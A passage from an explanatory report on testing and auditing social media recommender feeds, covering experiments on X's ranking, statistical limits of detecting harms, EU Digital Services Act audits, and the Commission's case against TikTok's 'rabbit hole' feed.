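The team then built a third feed for each person by picking, from the same twenty or so tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other party. Tweets attacking the other party remained about as common as before. A company that replaced engagement with stated preferences might therefore make its feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted avoided most of this problem. The result is tentative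 because a real service could choose from far more than twenty tweets, and half of the tweets used here came from a ranker that optimises for engagement.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the values that posts express with how much X promoted those posts. They found a mismatch between the values X promoted and the values users said they held, and traced it to tensions in what people engage with.

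### Re-ranking X from a browser

Comparing whole feeds can't show which of their many differences affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one of these differences in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025. They wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's For You feed and sends it to their server, which reorders it before it appears on the screen. As EurekAlert! notes, this needs no permission from the platform. The feed took about three seconds longer to load the first time.

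On the server, a language model scored each political post on eight factors, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that showed at least four of these counted as polarising. In the days before the team changed anything, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds changed during the last seven. One part, with 727 participants, moved polarising posts far down the feeds of about half of them, chosen at random. The other part, with 529 participants, added extra polarising posts. Northeastern Global News quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that the team "didn't remove anything", and participants who scrolled far enough would have reached the demoted posts.

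Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer polarising posts made them warmer by 2.11 degrees on average, and seeing more made them colder by 2.48. The team estimates that each change equals about three years of the recent trend in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Anger and sadness also changed in short surveys within the feed, but not in the survey on the day after the experiment.

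The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement, but its experiment had only a few hundred participants. A company should take much less reassurance from this than from a non-significant result among Facebook's 23,000. The resharing rate was 1.07% among people who got extra polarising posts and 0.52% in the control group. The test could not distinguish this doubling from chance, so it can't rule out that such posts raise resharing considerably.

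An assessor can test the rule "Posts with at least four of these eight factors go to the bottom." It has the same weak points as a limit on dieting videos, since both rely on a model's labels and a cutoff that somebody chose. But Piccardi and colleagues also measured how following the rule affected people.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

The null result from 2020 came from taking the ranked feed away from people who had been using it, possibly for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.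 The study therefore contains two experiments, one for each group, comparing people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the feed they were used to.

The results differed sharply. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
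| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. A small sample doesn't explain the small effects of switching off, because that experiment had 3,759 people and the other had only 1,206. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance, their hostility towards the other party or their satisfaction with life. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take longer than a few weeks to change.

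The team compared the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one. Conservative posts made up 14.6% and 17.1%, and liberal posts 32.0% and 33.0%. The ranking favoured conservative posts in that it increased their share by more, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in these participants' ranked feeds. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) is therefore wrong that conservative posts were more likely to appear there than liberal ones.

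Gauthier and colleagues think that changes in whom people follow explain much of the asymmetry. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who go back to a chronological feed still see the accounts that the ranking led them to follow, so part of its effect remains after they switch it off.

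The Facebook study's null result therefore shows only that removing the ranked feed for three months had little average effect on attitudes. The feed could still have shaped those attitudes earlier. The shift in political views on X was about 0.12 SD, roughly three times what an evenly split sample of 23,000 could usually detect, so imprecision probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The platform might explain it, since the studies covered different services, years and events.

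The comparison between the two halves of the X experiment has a weakness. The team selected at random who switched feeds, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as wanting more control over what they see. The asymmetry remained after the team adjusted for the measured differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could contribute to it.

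The experiment also doesn't explain why the ranking favoured conservative posts. A hand-set rule, the training data and the way users react to political posts could each produce the same result. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought the service. This finding makes a deliberate instruction from him a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't identify the cause.

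### Harm to a small group

Each of these experiments estimates the average effect of one version of a feed on the outcomes the researchers measured, over days or weeks. A parent or a court usually wants to know something narrower, such as the effect on teenagers who are already at risk.

Take a harm that affects 1% of users under the old version of a feed. Under the new version it rises to 3% among a vulnerable group that makes up 1% of users, and stays at 1% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes

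$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 3\% = 1.02\%$$

so tripling the risk for the vulnerable group moves the average by 0.02 percentage points. On a service with 150 million users, that is 30,000 more people harmed.

By the rule of thumb, a test would need about 3.9 million people in each group to detect the change in the overall rate. A study of 23,000 people split evenly would have about 115 vulnerable users in each half. There would be roughly one case of harm in one half and three or four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

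The problem is much easier if engineers can identify the vulnerable group, because they can then compare only its members. That takes about 760 members on each version, and a random sample of 76,000 users per version would contain that many. A large platform has enough users for either test. The obstacles are knowing which group to examine and having a record of the harm, since logs contain clicks and viewing times but not diagnoses. Testing every conceivable group would not solve this, because at the usual threshold for significance, testing 100 groups that the change did not affect will produce about five false alarms.

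The published experiments were far from able to do this. Gauthier and colleagues say that their sample was too small for reliable subgroup tests, although the effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues both recruited only adults, so their results are not direct evidence about the teenagers in the American trials. Piccardi and colleagues also required participants to use X on a computer and to have at least 5% political content in their feeds, which excluded about a quarter of the people they screened.

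### Slow effects and effects that spread

Longer tests could catch harms that build up slowly, but they cost more and lose more participants. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey in the study of switching feeds, 4,965 completed the last one. If the people who leave are the ones doing badly, the comparison becomes misleading. A company can follow accounts for years without surveys, but then it has to withhold a safety change from some users for all that time, and TikTok faces criticism for doing this.

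Tests can also fail because users affect one another. The calculation at the start assumed that each person's outcome depends only on the version they get. But on a social network, people in both groups read posts by the same authors, who adapt to whatever brings them readers.

If a new ranker doubled the views of angry posts, testing it on 1% of users would give an author's angry posts only about 1% more views, because the other 99% of the audience would still have the old ranker. Authors wouldn't notice the change until everyone had the new ranker, when angry posts would get twice the views and authors would have a good reason to write more of them. The test would measure the effect of reordering existing posts but miss the effect on what people write, which mattered most in the complaints about Facebook's ranking in 2018.

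Milli and colleagues note that their own study and the Facebook one may miss the effect of ranking on what people post. If years of engagement-based ranking had already taught people to write angrier tweets, both feeds in their study would contain those tweets, and comparing the two would understate the ranking's effect. Engineers can reduce the problem by assigning whole countries or groups of friends to the same version of the feed. However, this leaves far fewer units to compare, so the test can detect only larger effects. Assigning by country also doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people often write for readers in several countries.

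### Results about versions that no longer run

The findings also become outdated as the feeds change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook kept changing how much news its users see after the election study ended. Facebook had already dropped the emergency changes of 2020 in March 2021. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its ranking during a study without the researchers knowing.

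A company can deal with this by testing every new version, and large companies mostly do test how each version affects engagement. Outside researchers can't keep up with the new versions. The experiment on switching X's feed took place in the summer of 2023, and *Nature* published it on 18 February 2026. X had released the code of a new ranking system the month before.

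## Annual audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits every year, while outside researchers can test a feed only occasionally. The requirement applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025 it covered 23 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is a DSA auditor and examined TikTok in the first round, so it is partly reviewing its own industry.

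These audits are probably the closest legal equivalent to certifying a recommender, but the auditors assess whether the company met its duties over a set period, not whether a particular version of its system is safe.

### The duties that concern recommenders

Article 27 requires a platform to set out, in plain language, the main parameters its recommender uses and any options users have to influence them. "Parameters" here means criteria such as popularity or past likes, not the learned numbers in a neural network. The platform must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't have to disclose their weights. X could comply by explaining that replies count for more than likes because they show more interest, without giving the ten-to-one ratio in its August code.

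If a recommender has several options, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the screen where the feed appears. Article 38 also requires each recommender on a very large platform to have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

A platform could meet both articles by describing its feed properly and offering another one, even if it still led people down rabbit holes. Articles 34 and 35 cover that problem. Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including threats to public health, minors and democratic debate, and to do so again before launching any feature likely to affect those risks critically. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, but the law sets no numerical threshold for any of those three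 terms.

### How an audit works

Under Article 37, the company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for these audits. It entitles the auditor to see data, documents and algorithmic systems, question staff and use the company's testing environments. None of the academics who worked on the experiments on Facebook or X had that much access.

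For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level, without giving a percentage. An auditor who can't reach that level must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor guide to compliance with a particular duty. KPMG found that 6% of conclusions on individual duties were negative in 2025. If a platform had 75 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 1% of the time ($0.94^{75} \approx 0.01$). In practice, 19 of the 23 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion. Such an opinion might result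 from something unrelated to ranking, such as a late reply to a complaint.

The choice of criteria affects the result more. Before the audit, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Suppose a platform decides that at most 30% of a teenager's feed may concern one sensitive subject, and the true share is 28%. The auditor could conclude that the platform complied but comment that 30% looks high, for a result of "positive with comments".

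The rules also give the auditor much discretion over whether to experiment on the recommender. They distinguish a "substantive analytical procedure", an assessment of information, from a "test", which is a measurement, experiment or other check. The auditor must always test the company's internal controls, such as its approval procedures, but must test compliance only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test necessary. The European Commission goes further in the preamble, where it writes that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, for instance in simulated environments or by collecting data from the live service.

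### What the auditors did

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, auditors tested the same duty in quite different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares EY's public reports on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube with the public report on TikTok. For the requirement that users can change how their feed works, EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and found that the control existed and was easy to reach. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them.

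TikTok's auditor could not determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, because it lacked "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made to the recommender systems".

EY's check at YouTube was the closest of these to an experiment, but its report doesn't give the size of the effect. An option would count as an influence whether it replaced two videos in a feed of fifty or forty-five. TikTok's auditor asked a harder question, whether a control that works on the day of an inspection will still work after the next update. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its checks, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. That gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who ask easier questions.

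BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. For Article 27, BDO questioned staff, read X's terms and its public account of the recommender, and confirmed on the home screen that users could choose between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. For Article 38, it again relied on questions and inspection, and found at least one option that didn't use profiling. It gave X a positive conclusion on all these points. The published audit steps, which omit some details, mention no review of ranking code, no analysis of logs and no measurement of what either tab shows.

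Inspection is a reasonable way to check that a tab exists, but a much weaker way to check that a platform's explanations are true. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that TikTok put the label "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. The label is in plain language, so an auditor who read only the label would have no reason to object. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the label with the account's history.

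BDO also gave X a positive conclusion on Article 28's duty to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. BDO relied on a risk assessment that X made in 2023, before the audit period began. It checked that X removes users under 13, doesn't show personalised advertisements to those under 18, and keeps unsuitable advertisements away from them. None of the published audit steps covers the posts that X recommends to minors.

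### The 2025 conclusions

KPMG's comparison gives the share of each conclusion across the 2025 reports:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main ranking parameters (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Explain their relative importance (27.2) | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users switch between options (27.3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
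| Offer a feed without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences those risks, including the recommender (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the records for three years (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most often satisfied with the duty to keep records for three years, which has a measurable threshold, and least often with the duty to reduce risks, which is closest to what a parent means by safety. KPMG links the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the broad and subjective interpretation of those articles, and sees a need for more guidance.

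No platform, TikTok included, received a negative conclusion on Article 27 or 38 in 2025. A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on these provisions were negative. The improvement may be real, since companies had a year to fix their disclosures. But KPMG reports that many still say too little about how they weight their parameters, and that no company's internal controls over its recommender were good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

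### Duties that auditors left open

Most of the missing conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 concern social media platforms that the European Commission was already investigating, such as X. X's auditor, BDO, reached a positive conclusion on 51 of the platform's 75 duties, some with comments. For another 14, such as the duty to act in a crisis, no relevant event had occurred, so BDO could assess only whether X had a suitable procedure. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, which included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

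BDO explained that it could not identify every relevant risk or design suitable checks because it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. This isn't entirely convincing, because an auditor is supposed to form its own view from the law, the company's benchmarks and the evidence. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did this and gave negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35 while the Commission was investigating the same matters (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did most of the early audits, were trying to establish a practice of withholding opinions on matters under investigation. Their motive is understandable, since an auditor who clears a platform shortly before the Commission finds a breach will look careless.

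The gaps also led to inconsistent overall opinions. BDO gave X a negative opinion even though the rules require at least one negative conclusion for that and X had none. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but KPMG notes that they received no overall opinion. Someone comparing only the overall opinions would think that X had done worse.

As a result, auditors say least about recommender risks on the platforms that most worry the regulator. TikTok's auditor likewise gave no opinion in 2024 on the general duty to protect minors, because of Commission proceedings. The Commission itself told TikTok to change its feed in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

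### After a negative finding

A company whose audit report is not fully positive has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what the company will do. It may reject any of the auditor's recommendations if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures.

X replaced FTI with BDO after the critical first audit, though the timing doesn't prove that X wanted a milder auditor. FTI's report gave negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which cover systemic risks. BDO's report reached no conclusion on whether X had since met its main duties under those articles.

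The auditor FTI found that the pornography site Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors, and the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Pornhub argued that checks would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI, which Pornhub kept as its auditor, rejected this reasoning and repeated its finding the following year, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. This dispute is about age checks, but audits of recommendation systems follow the same procedure. An auditor can repeat a finding every year, but only a regulator or a court can make the company act on it.

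The Commission can impose stricter terms after it finds a breach. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over its public database of advertisements, a subject on which BDO had reached no conclusion. X then agreed to a plan that includes another outside audit, and this time it must carry out any recommendations in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Board for Digital Services, which helps coordinate enforcement, still considered the plan's audit measures insufficient. The plan covers advertisements and researchers' access to data, so it won't produce evidence about X's ranking.

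### What three million clean recommendations would prove

An auditor who wanted to measure a recommender's behaviour would have to rely on samples. The rules require a sample that represents the whole audit period and takes account of personalisation, changes to the service, and groups such as minors. They don't set a sample size, and the auditor has to justify its choice.

Suppose the auditor is looking for a clear failure, such as a recommendation that breaks the platform's own rules on self-harm. Let each recommendation fail independently with probability $p$. The chance of finding no failures in a sample of $n$ is

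$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. An auditor who finds no failures in $n$ recommendations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 3 million recommendations, that limit is one in a million.

At a failure rate of one in a million, a platform that makes 10 billion recommendations a day (an assumed figure) would produce 10,000 failures every day. The clean sample can't rule out these failures, though it doesn't show that they happen. To lower the upper limit to ten failures a day, the auditor would need a sample of 3 billion recommendations with no failures.

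The calculation also assumes that recommendations fail independently, which is a bad assumption for a personalised feed. Suppose the 3 million recommendations come from 10,000 accounts, with 300 from each. If the failures come in long runs on a few accounts, as in a rabbit hole, the effective sample is closer to 10,000 than to 3 million. The limit is then 3/10,000, or 0.03% of accounts, which is 13,500 people on a platform with 45 million users.

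Updates weaken the result further. If the company replaces its ranker every day and the auditor spreads the sample evenly over a year, each version contributes about 8,200 recommendations. If the auditor finds no failures among them, the sample supports only the claim that that version's failure rate is below about one in 2,700. Pooling the versions gives the stronger figure, but only as an average over the year, and the failure rate could have been higher in one week.

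Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The audit rules call for a "materiality threshold", stated in words or numbers, which is the size of deviation that would change the auditor's conclusion. BDO wrote that it had applied none for Articles 27, 28 and 38, "given the nature of this obligation". An auditor can check that a tab exists without a threshold, but Article 28 is the duty to keep minors safe. Without a threshold for that duty, even a perfect sample could not have shown whether the failure rate was acceptable.

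### Auditing the process or the outcome

Critics say auditors check procedures when they should check effects. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) says first-round auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess systemic risks, especially those from recommenders. Scott and Jahangir note that even the 2026 reports, some of which were unpublished when they wrote in December, don't address whether companies keep their users safe.

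Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods that auditors developed for company accounts. An invoice approval step will probably keep working unless somebody changes it, whereas a recommender may behave differently after each retraining. The researchers propose simulating users of known age and interests, then recording and analysing what the platform recommends to them.

Companies also object to the missing threshold. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that a regulated company should know with reasonable certainty how to comply, and that the DSA doesn't provide that certainty about "addictive design". The idea appears only in the preamble, which has no formal legal force, and the official report on good practice offers little guidance. If no one has said how much compulsive use is too much, neither the company nor its auditor can prove whether it exceeded the limit.

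BDO warns that assessing systemic risks is a matter of judgement, and that different but acceptable ways of measuring them can give materially different results. The best defence of auditing the process is that it leaves evidence two auditors could agree on, such as whether a company assessed a feature before launching it, who approved it, and whether anyone acted on the findings. Simulated users don't remove the need for judgement. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the conclusions, and that very detailed standards might fit some platforms badly.

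The defence is a good reason not to require auditors to declare a feed safe, but it doesn't justify leaving effects unmeasured. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors must judge whether measures against a risk are effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with the risk before and after introducing them. An auditor can report the size of a change without knowing what level of risk is acceptable. For example, it could find that a limit on repetitive videos had cut long runs of them in teenagers' feeds by 40%, or by 2%, and leave the Commission to decide whether that was enough.

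The company's own A/B tests would give a better answer than a before-and-after comparison, and the auditor has a right to the data it needs. Asking for a list of current experiments would check the company's process, but it could also reveal a control group like the one TikTok left without its protection.

Some of the missing benchmarks are beginning to appear. In 2024, Meta's auditors defined "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor by the user's stated age, Solarova and colleagues report. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a stated age is no longer sufficient, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with them. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a standard that the companies didn't write. According to KPMG's summary, they also call for settings such as camera access to be off by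 default for minors, which anyone with a test account can check. The summary mentions no limit on how repetitive a teenager's feed may be.

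## The European Commission's tests of TikTok's feed

The European Commission was testing TikTok's For You feed itself while auditors withheld opinions on matters under investigation. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that the feed breaches the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. This can harm people's mental health when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

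Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action elsewhere (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026).

### Two preliminary findings

The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender can draw people into rabbit holes (Article 34) or take effective measures against that risk (Article 35). According to the legal site SCL, the Commission thinks this starts when the system treats watching and liking as signs of interest. Someone who repeatedly watches weight-loss videos gets more of them, which may worsen an existing eating disorder.

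Officials said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's public assessment for 2025. There, TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even if every video is within the rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a wider category that also covers long hours of use and comparing oneself with others. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the category's overall risk from medium-high to medium.

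A single rating can't show whether dispersion, TikTok's method of spacing out similar videos, works. The rating could fall because reminders to take breaks shortened people's sessions, even if dispersion had no effect and rabbit holes remained as common as before.

Isola also points out that TikTok supported its lower rating with figures on removing videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so TikTok could switch it off without changing those figures. TikTok reported how many people used the tools that users operate themselves, but not what happened to their feeds. Isola's criticisms concern the public assessment. The Commission also has internal documents and may have relied on other evidence.

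### Testing without the exact algorithm

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", according to Martin.

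The investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. TikTok therefore can't answer the case just by removing more rule-breaking videos. Officials concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), citing Politico. The findings don't cover whether the feed also radicalises people politically.

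The Commission keeps its test methods secret, but a hypothetical experiment shows why investigators may not need a model's parameters. Suppose they set up 200 accounts with the same stated age and country, and randomly assign each account one of two scripts. Half the accounts watch every weight-loss video to the end and swipe past everything else. The other half finish a random selection of videos. After 500 videos, weight loss makes up 45% of what the first group receives and 4% of what the second receives. The accounts differed only in how they watched, so their viewing caused the gap. This is an A/B test in which the investigators vary the user's behaviour instead of the system.

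They could test a safeguard in the same way, by having half of the accounts with a weight-loss feed press "not interested".

Neither experiment would show where in the system the loop arises. Retrieval might fetch little except weight-loss videos, the ranking network might predict too much interest in them, or engineers might have set the weight on viewing time too high. TikTok's engineers would have to find the cause before they could fix it. The experiments also can't measure harm to mental health, because the accounts are scripted, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as clinical research. The investigators would need TikTok's own data to learn how many real people watch the way the scripted accounts do.

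It takes far less data to show that a safeguard fails than to certify that it works. Suppose a safeguard fails for only 1% of accounts that follow a certain script, and investigators run 20 such accounts. The chance that five or more end up in a rabbit hole is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

or less than one in 700,000. Five failures would therefore be strong evidence that the true failure rate is much higher than 1%. But if all 20 accounts stayed out of rabbit holes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

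The figure of 20,000 videos is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts received them. At the rate Chase Nasca's account received videos, a single account would be shown 20,000 in 37 days. If the videos were split evenly among 100 accounts, each would have received 200. Measuring how common rabbit holes are would require more than one account, although one could show how deep a rabbit hole goes.

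### What secret methods cost

Officials said they had to keep the specific test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. This worry is reasonable, because a company that knew the scripts could try to recognise the test accounts, for instance by their regular timing, and give them a more varied feed.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking choices that could determine the result. In the simple feedback model used for Nasca's account, where the user finished some sad videos and some others, the share of sad videos took ten batches to rise from 5% to 75%. If a test account finished every sad video and no others, the same recommender would send it only sad videos from the second batch on. TikTok could fairly object that hardly anyone watches like that. That objection would be much weaker if the Commission had based its scripts on the habits of real teenagers. The results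 also depend on which videos the experts counted as similar and how often they agreed with one another.

TikTok has the right to examine and challenge the Commission's evidence. But if the file leaves out the scripts, the company will have to respond to measurements it can't repeat.

The Commission could allow more scrutiny without publishing everything. Outside specialists bound to confidentiality could repeat the tests, or the Commission could publish old scripts after switching to new ones. It could also publish the number of accounts, the spread of the results and how often the experts agreed, since these would be of little help to anyone trying to game the tests.

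For now, studies by Amnesty International give some support to the Commission's findings. Amnesty's researcher Dittmer writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) that these findings closely resemble those of two Amnesty studies. Amnesty found that the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't neutral, but other researchers can at least examine its published work.

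### Why TikTok's tools may not break the loop

The Commission preliminarily concluded that dispersion doesn't reduce similar videos enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which quotes most of the Commission's statement in Romanian, reports the Commission's explanation that the button stops working because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something.

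A refresh could fail even if the tool works as intended. It clears what the system has learned about a user but doesn't change the user's habits, so a system that learns from viewing time will probably learn much the same thing again. New York also alleges that TikTok goes back to the old history after 200 videos, which, if true, would be a second reason for a refresh to fail.

The "not interested" button can be ineffective even if one press counts for much more than one view. In an example with invented weights, a system might add 1 to its interest score for a subject when the user finishes a video on it, and subtract 10 when the user presses the button. An account that receives 540 videos a day, 5% of them about dieting, gets 27 dieting videos. If the user presses the button on one and finishes 12 of the others, the score for dieting still rises by 12 − 10 = 2.

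Someone who presses "not interested" and then keeps watching similar videos may want TikTok to stop showing them because they are hard to resist. The Commission would have TikTok give the button press priority over the viewing. This is easier to justify for dieting videos shown to a teenager than for every subject and every user, since people also press buttons by mistake or change their minds.

### The remedies as a specification

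At this stage the Commission considers that TikTok needs to redesign the feed. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists its suggestions, which an assessor could check to different degrees:

| Suggested change | What an assessor could check | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disable viewing time as a signal | Whether accounts that differ only in viewing time get similar feeds | Which related signals TikTok must also drop |
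| Give explicit preferences more weight | How far a subject's share falls after a press of "not interested" | How far it must fall, and for how long |
| Make the controls easier to find and use | How many steps each control takes | How many steps are too many |
| Test the algorithm regularly | Whether TikTok ran the tests | What to measure, and what counts as a pass |

The number of steps is the easiest of these to turn into a rule. In a separate DSA case, about reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, Meta promised to let users reach its reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Commission then made the promise binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

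Disabling viewing time is less straightforward, because TikTok could remove it from the ranking formula, from the things the network learns to predict, or from the user history the network receives. Removing it only from the formula might have little effect if the network still used past viewing times to predict likes.

Other data can also stand in for viewing time. On a feed that shows one video after another, let $t_i$ be the moment when video $i$ starts. The time spent on it is then

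$$T_i = t_{i+1} - t_i$$

A network that receives the start times could learn to do this subtraction, even if engineers deleted every field called "viewing time". Replays and early swipes carry some of the same information.

An assessor can test for such substitutes without having to list them. Let $e(h)$ be the part of a user's history $h$ that the system may still use: which videos it showed, in what order, and which buttons the user pressed. Let $F(h)$ give the probabilities of what it recommends next. The requirement is then

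$$e(h) = e(h') \;\Rightarrow\; F(h) = F(h')$$

for any two histories $h$ and $h'$. In other words, if two histories differ only in how long the user watched, the recommendations should not depend on which of them the user has. This has the same form as the properties that formal verification tries to prove, and here somebody can actually write down the condition on the output.

An assessor outside TikTok could run two groups of accounts at the same time, with the same button presses, and have only one group linger on dieting videos. Once every account has been shown the same number of videos, dieting videos should make up about the same share in both groups. If that share varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 400 accounts per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

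A feed could pass this test and still lead people into rabbit holes. The Commission's explanation of the loop includes likes as well as views, so a user who liked every dieting video could keep getting more. TikTok would also lose a signal that YouTube had adopted to counter clickbait. If TikTok relied more on comments and shares instead, the feed might favour whatever provokes people, as Facebook's did.

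No one can test the request to give explicit preferences more weight until it includes numbers. A rule might require that after a user presses "not interested" once, the subject's share of the next 1,000 videos falls by at least 80%, even if the user finishes every remaining video about it. Someone would still have to decide whether pressing it on a dieting video refers to dieting, the creator or the background song. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors already distinguish explicit input from engagement signals such as scrolling. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, they recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed, but that phrase doesn't specify how large the change must be or how long it must last.

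Regular testing is the vaguest of the suggestions. TikTok already ran tests in 2022, including the one that withheld dispersion from 15 million Americans. A useful requirement would have to specify which outcome to measure, in which groups of users, and what result would stop a release.

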